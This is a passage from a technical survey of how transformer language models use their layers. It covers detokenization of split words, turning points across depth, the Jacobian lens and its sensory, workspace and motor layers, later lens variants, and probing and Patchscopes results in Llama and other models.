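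Small effects are ambiguous too. If layers 2 to 6 all help combine `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, the model may lose any one of them and still represent *northeastern*. Later layers can also make up for an error, which researchers call self-repair. A fairer test of detokenization would use mean ablation and compare the damage after the last token of a split word with the damage after a single-token word, a difference that an average over a million tokens hides.

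*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) objects to the attention evidence because a gradual fall in attention to the previous five tokens might only mean that later layers attend to more distant tokens or to a broader set. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests another explanation. In middle layers, much of the attention goes to a sink, a token (usually the first in the text) that receives a large weight regardless of its relevance. Since each head's weights sum to one, a sink takes weight away from nearby tokens even if the head isn't drawing on wider context. The paper also describes attention as diffuse in the early layers and places the sharply position-based heads in the late ones, which is hard to reconcile with a simple progression from local to global.

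The deletion experiments didn't establish where the first of the four stages occurs, but its proposed location is probably about right. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used activation patching, which doesn't delete layers, in twelve language models and found that detokenization is concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers, or roughly the first two to ten layers of a 32-layer model.

### Is there a turning point in the middle?

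Csordás and colleagues studied which layers produce results that later layers use. They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten primary-school maths problems, since earlier studies had found mathematics unusually sensitive to missing layers. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half had a much weaker effect on later layers, although the second-half layers mattered just as much for the output.

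In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The result is more convincing because they reported the largest change they found rather than the average, though ten problems are a small sample. If the same holds for ordinary prose, whatever a later word needs from *northeastern* must already be in the stream at `astern` by about the middle of the network. The second half at that position would serve mainly to predict the next token.

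This fits the last two of the four stages well, since "ensembling" suggests layers that contribute to the output without depending much on each other. The first half is harder to match. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the stream, where a positive value means the layer strengthens what is already there and a negative value means it erases it. The first layer scored near zero, which they read as a sign that it brings in context from neighbouring tokens. A brief, mostly positive phase followed, and then most layers up to the midpoint erased more than they strengthened. That is odd for a stage that builds features, but they point out that the measure can't detect new features that a layer writes while it erases old ones.

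They put the turning point near the middle on every measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that its location depends on how one measures it. They used three definitions: the layer where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on a test of everyday language understanding, the turning points were as follows, as fractions of total depth:

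| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In the largest model, the change in cosine similarity comes about 17 layers before the change in the lens's predictions. The two changes may not be the same event, and the thresholds of one half and 0.3 are arbitrary. The paper acknowledges that the lens measures are somewhat unstable. In one model on maths problems, the turning point was at 7% of depth by the divergence measure, but at 61% and 86% by the other two. A boundary between "features" and "predictions" is therefore hard to place at any particular layer.

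The cosine column is fairly stable across model sizes. Csordás and colleagues found something similar when they trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Each layer of the larger model was best predicted from the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers, which partly justifies comparing models by relative depth. However, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports that the depth of detokenization varies with how a model encodes position, not with its size.

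### Different tokens, tasks and architectures

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more of the network on harder problems, either in competition mathematics of increasing difficulty or in questions that chain several facts together. Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase in network use from everyday language to olympiad-level problems, or from ordinary models to versions trained to reason at length. They suggest that the reasoning models gain from writing more tokens, not from computing more deeply at each one.

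This seems to conflict with the finding by Gupta and colleagues that function words reach the top rank in much earlier layers than content words, but both results can hold, because a token can be readable early while the later layers still do their usual processing. Gupta and colleagues also found that the prediction read out at layer 10 matched the final one almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words. Their results come closest to being evidence for the token-specific paths that Lad and colleagues allowed for, though the tuned lens's possible bias towards frequent words weakens them.

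The number of stages also varies between studies. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes three. Early layers mix information across tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine the prediction. The middle stage begins where massive activations, a few extremely large values in the hidden states, appear, and ends where they disappear. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) again describes four stages, but they are specific to arithmetic. The model recognizes the type of problem, plans the operation, attaches the numbers to it, and computes the answer. The pattern recurred in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. These divisions needn't conflict with that of Lad and colleagues, because each describes a different aspect of the same layers, but four is not a fixed number of parts in a transformer.

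Looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, show that a stage of processing can recur at several depths within one run. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured how widely attention spreads at each step. In Ouro, a model trained with loops from the start, every pass through the block resembled a complete run through an ordinary Llama model. When developers converted an existing model into a looped one, the layers before and after the loop kept the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones.

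The looped model Huginn was an exception, and its attention pattern did not resemble that of any ordinary model the researchers knew of. They attribute this to Huginn rescaling the residual stream at every layer, which prevents very large values, called massive activations, from forming. In an ordinary model, disabling the MLP that produces massive activations also disrupted the usual stages. So at least some of the depth pattern depends on how an architecture handles these activations, and a language model can work without that part.

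## The Jacobian lens and a three-part division of depth

The logit and tuned lenses are unreliable in early layers, and deleting a layer doesn't reveal what it contains. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a lens based on cause and effect, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used it to divide the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three ranges of layers. The first boundary is a little over a third of the way through, just after the layers where activation patching places detokenization in other models. Later work suggests that the lens misses much of what early layers contain. The lens's labels are also limited to single tokens.

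### Averaging the effect of a small change

Suppose a researcher slightly raises one number in the hidden state after layer ℓ and lets the model run on. The final hidden state changes at the same position and, because of attention, at later positions too. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these effects. Its entry in row i and column k is the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of change in the k-th number of the earlier one. A single Jacobian covers one pair of positions in one text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over many pairs in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

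J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t.

The lens puts this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers, and then normalizes and unembeds as usual:

JacobianLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(J_ℓ h_ℓ).

(For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

An invented model with two numbers per hidden state illustrates the arithmetic. Its unembedding has no normalization and uses the first number of the final state as the score for *cat* and the second as the score for *dog*. The table shows how much each number in the final state changes per unit increase in each number of an earlier state.

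| Number raised | Text A | Text B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.8, 2) | (−0.8, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Second | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

For the hidden state (3, 1), the Jacobian lens gives 3 × (0, 1.5) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 4.5), so *dog* ranks first. The logit lens uses (3, 1) directly and ranks *cat* first. In this model the two coordinates swap roles between the early layer and the output, and the average Jacobian corrects for that. The first coordinate also affects *cat*, but in opposite directions in the two texts, so this effect cancels in the average. The averaging is meant to remove such effects, because the lens should show what a hidden state disposes the model to output across texts.

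The tuned lens also has one matrix per layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output, whereas the Jacobian lens measures effects. To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six kinds of prompt that require the model to work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered this word most reliably on all six, even when they computed its average from only ten texts. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the word from the residual stream changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but they don't count this as a defect because they wanted to see the computation, not its result.

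Neel Nanda, who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation, thinks the later positions explain much of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. He notes that when the average covers only the current position, the Jacobian lens scores only slightly better. The later positions should help with token groups, since what a model retrieves at the end of a name is mostly useful later in the text. After *Michael Jordan*, for example, the word *basketball* is unlikely to come next but quite likely to come soon.

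Averaging also limits what the lens can find. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derives that the lens favours directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant across positions and has a consistent effect in different contexts. Suppose that a model, while combining the fragments of *northeastern*, stores at `he` the information that the previous token was `ort`, and uses it only once, to build the word. This information would have none of these properties, so the lens could miss it even if detokenization depended on it.

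### Sensory, workspace and motor layers

Gurnee and colleagues analysed 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through. At each layer, the lens has one vector per vocabulary token. The researchers compared these sets of vectors between layers using centered kernel alignment, which Lad and colleagues had applied to hidden states. The layers fell into three blocks, which they call "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". The workspace runs from about layer 38 to layer 92 and is named after a neuroscience theory of a shared store that many processes can use.

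In one example, the model copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" after an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. With the lens applied at `ook`, a fragment of *crookedly*, *orange* ranked first in the middle layers, and `edly`, which completes the word, ranked first in the last few layers. Readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise.

Four measures support the division. The first is how often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token. The second, excess kurtosis, is near zero when the lens's token scores form a bell curve and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. The third, persistence, is how often the same token still ranks first a few positions later, compared with how often this happens when the positions are shuffled. The fourth, effective dimensionality, is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to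 account for most of the variation among the lens's vectors.

| Measure | Sensory | Workspace | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | near zero | rises slowly | rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | near zero | high | falls |
| Persistence | near chance | high | falls towards chance |
| Effective dimensionality | low | high | slightly higher |

All four measures depend on the same matrices J_ℓ. If J_ℓ is a poor approximation in the early layers, all four will be low there whatever those layers contain, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the three-part division than it seems. The boundaries may also be less sharp than they look in the plots. Gurnee and colleagues say that skipping layers exaggerates the sharpness, and that in some models the change is more gradual or the blocks contain smaller blocks.

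The later boundary, between the workspace and motor layers, is the less certain of the two. The researchers chose it after looking at the data and acknowledge that they have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from a motor one. Predictions of the next token sometimes appear in the workspace too, and its upper layers seem to be partly about output already. One experiment used a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies *France* without naming it. In one task the model had to name the country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the *France* direction from layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say *France* in both tasks. Removing it from layers 38–54 barely affected the first task, but in the second the model wrongly said *France* about five times as often. The earlier workspace layers therefore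 seem to help represent which country to avoid, while the later ones push towards saying the word.

The three ranges don't line up neatly with the four stages of Lad and colleagues. The workspace continues unbroken through the midpoint, where they placed the start of prediction. The motor range begins close to some of the late turning points that Hu and colleagues found with the logit lens in Qwen models.

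Results can also appear one after another within the workspace. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later and later layers. To check this without the lens, the researchers averaged hidden states over many prompts that shared an intermediate value, then added the difference between two such averages at a single layer. Changing the 21 altered the answer when done around layer 71, changing the 42 when done around layer 79, and changing the 49 only when done in the last few layers. Nanda considers this good corroboration because the vectors did not come from the Jacobian lens, but he also warns that skipped layers could make the steps look more separate than they are.

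### Words made from two embeddings

A test with blended words gives evidence for the first boundary that doesn't depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the input embeddings of two countries:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A.

There were 16 pairs of single-token country names and 40 sentences. For each, they raised α from 0 to 1 and saved the hidden state h_α at the blended position after every layer. They then measured how far the state had moved along the line from pure B to pure A, which amounts to

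share = (h_α − h₀) · (h₁ − h₀) / ‖h₁ − h₀‖².

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers it rose roughly in proportion to α, so an even blend produced a state about halfway between the two countries. From about layer 38 it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. For the most ambiguous blends, most sentences were near one country or the other by the middle of the workspace.

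The change builds up over several layers. One measure of its sharpness is its width, the increase in α needed to raise the share from 10% to 90%. The width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, and it reached its minimum somewhat earlier in the part of the state along the two countries' lens vectors. Layer 38 is near the end of this process.

A second sign requires no lens. Near the start of the workspace, the directions in which MLP neurons write to the stream match the next layer's attention weights unusually well, but shortly afterwards they no longer do. Together with the blending test, this makes it likely that something in Sonnet 4.5 changes about a third of the way through. It is less clear that the change involves grouping, because both countries in the blending test were single tokens, so the model had to settle on one of two words but did not have to assemble either. The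 blends are also inputs that never occur in ordinary text. A closer test of grouping would blend *Michael* with another first name before *Jordan* and find the layer at which the state at `Jordan` settles on one person.

### Are the early layers empty?

Gurnee and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the noise in the first third, and wrote that they didn't know which was right. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail there because the average Jacobian has to approximate almost the whole network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists the restricted range of layers among the lens's limitations.

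Blank, Bhatia and Nanda showed in *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (August 2026) that the failure of the lens is at least part of the answer. They suspected that errors accumulate as the Jacobian is calculated back through many layers. In this calculation, their R-lens treats the scale factor in each normalization and the non-linear factor in the MLP's activation function as constants, and it splits the effect evenly where two branches of the MLP multiply each other. These changes don't affect the model's output. The table shows the layer at which each lens first displayed the relevant word in three of their examples.

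| Text (position of the reading in italics) | Word | R-lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the country where *sushi* originated is | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| The athlete Michael *Jordan* plays the sport of | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| *aganst* (misspelled) | against | 4 | never |

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the accompanying release, covers eight open models with roughly 30 to 60 layers, so layer 4 is very early in all of them. The misspelling is the most relevant example for grouping. A misspelled word seldom has its own token, so by layer 4 the model had probably combined several fragments and identified the intended word. *Basketball* at `Jordan` may be a similar case, though the surname alone could suggest the sport.

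These examples are hand-picked, but broader tests support them. The R-lens recovered intermediate words more often than the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest of each of two types, and its advantage grew with model size. The team also removed the directions for intermediate words from the hidden states on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all models, accuracy fell more when they removed the R-lens's directions than when they removed the other lenses'. This held even when they changed only the first half of the layers, except in two smaller models. The readings from early layers therefore correspond to something the models use.

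Early layers aren't empty, but they may still work differently from the middle ones. Many of the R-lens's early readings are closely related to the current token, such as *fifth* for *fourth*. *Japan* in layer 2 could likewise be a fixed association with the word *sushi* rather than a step towards naming a capital. The number of blocks also depends on the lens. For the open model Qwen3.6-27B, centered kernel alignment gave four or five blocks with the Jacobian lens and two or three with the R-lens. The three-part division therefore may not apply to every model, and a noisy reading doesn't prove that a layer has not yet grouped any tokens.

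### Objections and replications

Much of the evidence for the workspace comes from swapping one word's direction for another's in the hidden state. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows *spider*, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced *spider* with *ant*, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

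Nanda considered whether such an exchange could work without any intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities. Or the vectors for *France* and *Paris* might be similar, so that replacing one partly replaces the other. In either case, exchanging *Paris* directly should work about as well as exchanging *France*. Gurnee and colleagues tested this and found that in the workspace layers, exchanging the intermediate word was considerably more effective than exchanging the answer. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both alternatives. But when he, Blank and Bhatia reproduced the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, the two exchanges were about equally effective on some prompts.

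He also doubts that concepts match vocabulary tokens one to one. Many tokenizers split numbers into digits, but a model that computes 22 as an intermediate step probably has a direction for the whole number. He thinks the lens gives a useful but rough approximation of the model's working memory, which will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and that other methods could approximate the same thing. He is less sure about the finding that English words appear in the middle layers when the model processes other languages, because English tokens may have larger unembedding vectors and so reach the top ranks more easily.

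The reproduction on Qwen used 25 texts to compute the average and found broadly the same effects as in Claude. Ostrow likewise found that in open models the lens is better than standard methods at picking out the kind of direction his theory predicts.

*J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result for much smaller models. On 60 prompts, the model's own next token ranked lower under the Jacobian lens than under the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the next size up (355 million). This is not a fair test of the original claims, since the Jacobian lens also came last at next-token prediction in Anthropic's comparison. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens further ahead, which is stronger evidence against those claims. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and models this small may do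 little multi-step computation for a lens to reveal.

### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept without its own token can appear only in pieces. When a model represents *photosynthesis*, the lens shows at most `phot`. For *northeastern* in Llama 2, it would show at most `_n`. The vocabulary thus affects which concepts seem to be present. Nanda's group found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" often appeared in Qwen at ambiguous sentences. They suspect that models with mainly English vocabularies represent the same idea but have no single token for it.

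Gurnee and colleagues proposed a remedy, the Template Lens, which has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words. For every word w, a model wrote short passages that end just where w would come next. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get μ_w, and calculated

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ),

where μ is the average over the other words and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. The inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot in all the passages, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The result is a direction along which the passages leading up to w stand apart from all the others.

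One test compared the two lenses on 126 two-step prompts with an unstated intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens did well on single tokens and much worse on longer concepts, and averaging its scores over a concept's tokens didn't help. The Template Lens did about equally well at all lengths. Another test asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Replacing the *Tchaikovsky* template with the *Beethoven* template changed the answer from Russian to German, but making the same swap with the Jacobian lens's vectors for the names' first tokens, `tch` and `beeth`, did not. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the whole name that differs from that of its first token.

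Like the tuned lens, the Template Lens tends to show the final answer too early, so it is a poor guide to the layer at which a name first becomes available. It also needs a list of words in advance and a few hundred model runs per word. The paper's other extension, the Oracle Lens, avoids the list by training additional models to generate candidate phrases that account for a hidden state, but this takes much more compute.

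### Proposing a concept and scoring it

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. In the paper's main example, Llama 3.1 8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer *event horizon*, it should first identify the object as a *black hole*. At layer 24 the Jacobian lens ranks `black` eighth, but that token could just as well be the start of *black coffee*.

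The first step, called Propose, takes tokens from various parts of the lens's ranking as possible first tokens of a concept. The model receives the original prompt and one of these tokens, and completes the phrase. The most probable completions become candidates.

The second step, Score, finds a vector for each candidate. The researchers insert the candidate C into a fixed text that asks the model to remember a concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. They save the hidden states at selected positions t in the sentence about Paris, subtract the usual state μ_t at each position, and take a weighted average:

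v_C = Σ w_t (h_t(C) − μ_t).

Only the candidate varies in this text, so what remains should mostly reflect the candidate. A further calculation translates v_C to the layer under study. The score depends on how closely the vector's effect on the output, as estimated by J_ℓ, matches that of the original hidden state. Concepts and single tokens are ranked together, and *black hole* ranks first in the example.

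Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts, each hinting at an unstated concept that is several tokens long. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the concept reached the top ten in at least one of the model's workspace layers.

| Model | Concept Lens with Jacobian lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 |
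| Qwen3 14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 |
| Average | 36.6 | 54.5 | 21.7 |

The Template Lens did worse in large part because its candidate list, even with 38,400 entries, contained only about a quarter of the concepts. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts with the Jacobian-lens version and 68–81% with the Template Lens.

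Propose's score depends on the original hidden state, even though the model reads the prompt again and could solve the riddle afresh. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept 89.9% of the time. But when the researchers kept the candidates fixed and substituted a hidden state from a paired prompt, the ranking shifted towards that prompt's concept. They also exchanged one concept's vector for another's inside the model. Depending on the model and the lens, this brought the other concept's answer into the top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with 2–5% for random vectors of the same size. Even when a prompt hints at *black hole*, the model may not represent that concept on the way to an answer, so in some of the failures there may have been nothing to find.

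The clearest test of grouping uses words whose correct representation is known. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and split each into two fragments, such as `air` and `port`. They calculated a vector from the split version and compared it with the Jacobian lens's vectors for all 500 whole words. The closest match was the right word 98.0–99.8% of the time, compared with 29–58% using the vector for the first fragment alone and 23–67% using the average of the two fragments' vectors. After reading `air` and `port`, the models therefore carry forward something very close to their usual representation of *airport*, and neither the first fragment nor a simple average can account for it. The vector comes from the later sentence about Paris, so the test shows that the models have combined the fragments by then, but not which layer combined them.

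## Probing for whole words and group boundaries

Concept Lens showed that models combine `air` and `port` into something close to *airport*, but not in which layer. In 2024 two groups looked for the layer, both mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at a word's last token identifies the whole word, and Feucht and colleagues tested whether it still identifies the separate tokens. Over the early layers, the word becomes easier to decode and the tokens become harder, as one would expect if the network replaces the tokens with a representation of the word. But the depth at which this happens varies greatly with the method, and a probe may fail to find the tokens for reasons unrelated to grouping.

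### Real words and scrambled words

Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens, and made non-words by shuffling the tokens between words. Each token kept its usual kind of position, so the `ing` of *directing* still came last. The non-words differed from real words only in which tokens were combined.

The probe stored the hidden states at the last tokens of 80% of the items, together with their labels. It then classified each remaining item using the labels of the four closest stored states. Because the probe has no weights to train, it can do little to combine fragments that the network has kept separate. It works only if the states of real words already lie near each other and away from those of non-words.

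In the first layers, accuracy was close to 50%, the level expected from random guessing. It climbed between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed the same rise and fall.

The probe might have learned only that some fragments often follow each other. To check this, the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens. These tokens also occur in familiar sequences, but the word is not yet complete. Accuracy reached only 61%.

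This control is useful but not conclusive. In a three-token word, the second-to-last token comes after one join between fragments and the last token after two, so a network that only detected unusual joins would also do better at the last token. That can't be the whole explanation, because 53% of the words had two tokens and therefore only one join. If the probe had scored just 61% on those words, it could not have exceeded about 79% overall, even with a perfect score on the rest (assuming the non-words had similar lengths).

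The probe's mistakes suggest that familiarity matters. The real words it misclassified were often rare, such as *Unitarianism*, and the non-words it misclassified, such as *nonwith*, tended to resemble real words. But distinguishing words from non-words doesn't show that the hidden state at the end of *directing* represents that particular word.

### Matching a split word to its own embedding

To identify particular words, Kaplan and colleagues took words from Wikipedia that are single tokens in Llama 2 and split them into two to five pieces, so that *cats* might become `ca` and `ts`. The vocabulary still contains an input embedding for the unsplit word, which provides a known target. If the model combines the pieces, the hidden state at `ts` should come to resemble the embedding of *cats*.

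The comparison is a logit lens that uses the input embedding instead of the unembedding, so it tests for the current word rather than the next one. The original word counts as retrieved only if it ranks first among the roughly 32,000 tokens. Cosine similarity gave nearly the same results, so the length of the embedding vectors does not explain the results.

Retrieval began to rise after layer 4, was high from layer 8, and peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. The researchers attribute the later decline to the state beginning to represent the next token. For 93.2% of the words, the closest embedding was the right one in at least one layer, but this is a lenient measure because a word counts if it is matched in any of more than thirty layers.

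Spelling mistakes are a harder test because they change the letters as well as the split. *Development* without its *p* is split into `de`, `vel` and `oment`. At the best layer, about 40% of the misspelled words matched the correct embedding, and 66% matched in at least one layer. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) applied the same kind of readout to text split into single characters. Under a looser criterion that accepted any of several top-ranked tokens, 51.1% to 96.8% of the distinct original tokens were recoverable, depending on the model and dataset.

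This test can't be used for words like *northeastern*, which have no embedding of their own.

### Getting the model to repeat a word

For words without an embedding, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method in which the model itself translates a hidden state into text. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, describe the general procedure. A researcher runs the model on a source text and saves the hidden state h at position i after layer ℓ. The model then starts on a second text, the inspection prompt, and at position i* and layer ℓ* the researcher replaces its hidden state with the saved one:

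h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ)).

The function f can translate between models or layers, but in the simplest case it leaves the vector unchanged. The model then continues from the altered state and generates its output.

Llama 2 splits *unhappiness* into the tokens `un`, `h` and `appiness`. Kaplan and colleagues saved the hidden state at `appiness`, then ran the model on the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" with that hidden state in place of X at the input layer. The model had never received such a vector as input during training, and the prompt contained no other trace of the word. They counted the run as a success only if the model wrote out the whole word, which here meant producing three tokens from a single vector.

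With states from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64% of multi-token words correctly. It repeated 77.4% correctly from at least one layer.

Unlike a probe, Patchscopes needs no labelled examples or fixed list of answers. Hussein and colleagues compared the two methods on eight fact-extraction tasks. Patchscopes did better in early layers on seven tasks, while probes did better in some later layers on four. They also used Patchscopes to get descriptions of named people and places. For *Diana, Princess of Wales*, they took the state at *Wales* from each layer of a 40-layer model and inserted it into a prompt made of names followed by descriptions. Across many examples of this kind, the description usually became correct in the first half of the network. The examples suggest that the state takes in the tokens of a name from last to first, but Hussein and colleagues say that this needs testing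 on a larger scale.

The 22.6% is easy to misread. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their term for the words a model can recognise beyond its official vocabulary. They may well be right about many rare words. However, the method can also fail because the prompt is unsuitable or because the model can't read a state from that layer at its input. The share also depends on the text. When the researchers later looked for words to add to the vocabulary, they could decode about 73% of the candidates from Wikipedia, 58% of those from biomedical abstracts and only 16% of those from Arabic Wikipedia. (The candidates had to meet different frequency thresholds in each.)

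### Why the readouts peak at different depths

In the same model, Patchscopes works best around layer 6 and the embedding match around layer 15. The choice of words may explain part of the gap, since one experiment used words that Llama 2 always splits and the other used words that it normally doesn't. But the two methods also require different things of a hidden state.

To match an embedding, the state has to point in nearly the same direction as a particular input vector. The state at `ts` starts out as the embedding of `ts`, and later layers have to add enough of *cats*, and remove enough of everything else, for *cats* to rank first. Patchscopes doesn't require this match, because the inserted state passes through the whole network again. A state from layer 6 only has to contain enough information for the model to finish identifying the word in those 32 additional layers.

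This also helps to explain why Patchscopes declines so early. Every state enters at the input layer, where the network normally receives plain embeddings. The later the layer a state comes from, the more it contains about the context and the next token, and the less it resembles the embeddings the first layer was trained on. Hussein and colleagues recommend starting with the same layer for source and target, and using an earlier target layer for open-ended descriptions. If Kaplan and colleagues had inserted each state at the layer it came from, the decline after layer 7 might have been smaller.

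A third approach, in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, places the crucial step even earlier. It also splits single-token words, but compares the split word with the same word unsplit, both at layer 30. The cosine similarity between the two states, which the paper calls canonicity, measures how close the model came to its usual representation of the word. Splitting *advanced* into `_ad` and `vanced` works well, but splitting it into `_advance` and `d` does not, and the model continues as if the `d` began a new word.

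The researchers tested which layer settles whether the model reconstructs a word well. They took the hidden state at the last fragment of a well-reconstructed word and copied it into a run on a poorly reconstructed word, one layer at a time. For two-token words, copying the state after layer 2 closed 80% of the gap to the first word's usual representation. For six-token words, closing that much of the gap required copying the state after layer 6. By then the last position has nearly all the information it needs from the earlier fragments, although later layers may still have to put it into its final form.

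| Test in Llama 2 7B | Words | The hidden state must | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the state into another run | Artificially split | Lead later layers to the right word | Layer 2 (two tokens) to 6 (six tokens) |
| Patchscopes | Naturally split | Enable the model to write the word | Best at layers 5–7 |
| Nearest-neighbour probe | Naturally split | Resemble those of other real words | Peak at layer 13 |
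| Match to input embedding | Artificially split | Point towards the word's embedding | Peak around layer 15 |

Much of the disagreement about where detokenization happens arises because the tests require different things. Layer 15 is where the assembled representation of *cats* looks most like a vector from the embedding table, not where the model assembles the word. Nothing in the later computation obviously depends on that resemblance.

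A linear probe in the same study supports the early timing. The researchers ranked split words by how well the model reconstructed them, kept the best and worst fifths, and set the probe's direction to the difference between the two groups' average states at layer 2. A random word from the best fifth scored higher than a random word from the worst fifth 94% of the time for words presented alone and 97% for words in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, the figure fell to chance. Leaving out the middle three fifths made the task easier, but the result still shows that the layer 2 state strongly indicates whether the model will combine the tokens successfully. All these words had a single-token version, so the timing could differ for words without one, such as *northeastern*.

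### How much of a name is at its last token

A model could also pass a Patchscopes test by guessing. Few English words end in `appiness`, so the last fragment nearly identifies *unhappiness*. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, retrieval rose quickly only around layers 3 and 4. Guessing is hard to reconcile with that delay, since the last fragment is available from the start, but a stricter control would still help.

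*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) tests whether a model can reproduce a whole name from the hidden state at its last token alone. It uses a standard collection of sentences in which people, places and organisations are marked, and models from the Pythia and Phi families with up to 7 billion parameters. The method resembles Patchscopes, but replaces the written instruction to repeat the word with a trained vector, one for each layer, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and the middle layers gave the best results.

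The control experiment replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same texts and trained new vectors. The best model, Phi-2, reproduced only 9% of the sequences. The last token therefore doesn't contain a general record of the two tokens before it that the method could read out, so something about names makes them recoverable.

In the same study, Phi-2 reproduced 33% of the names from the last token's input embedding, which contains no information about any earlier token. Some of these names were single tokens (about 13% of the test set), and the model presumably guessed the others from their endings. So only the rise from 33% to about 64% in Phi-2's middle layers, roughly half of the headline figure of 65%, requires the network to have combined tokens.

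A name's frequency in a large training collection mattered more than its number of tokens. This fits the errors on rare words in Kaplan and colleagues' first experiment, and it suggests that the inner lexicon has no sharp boundary. A model may store a common name as one unit, a rarer one less completely, and a new one hardly at all.

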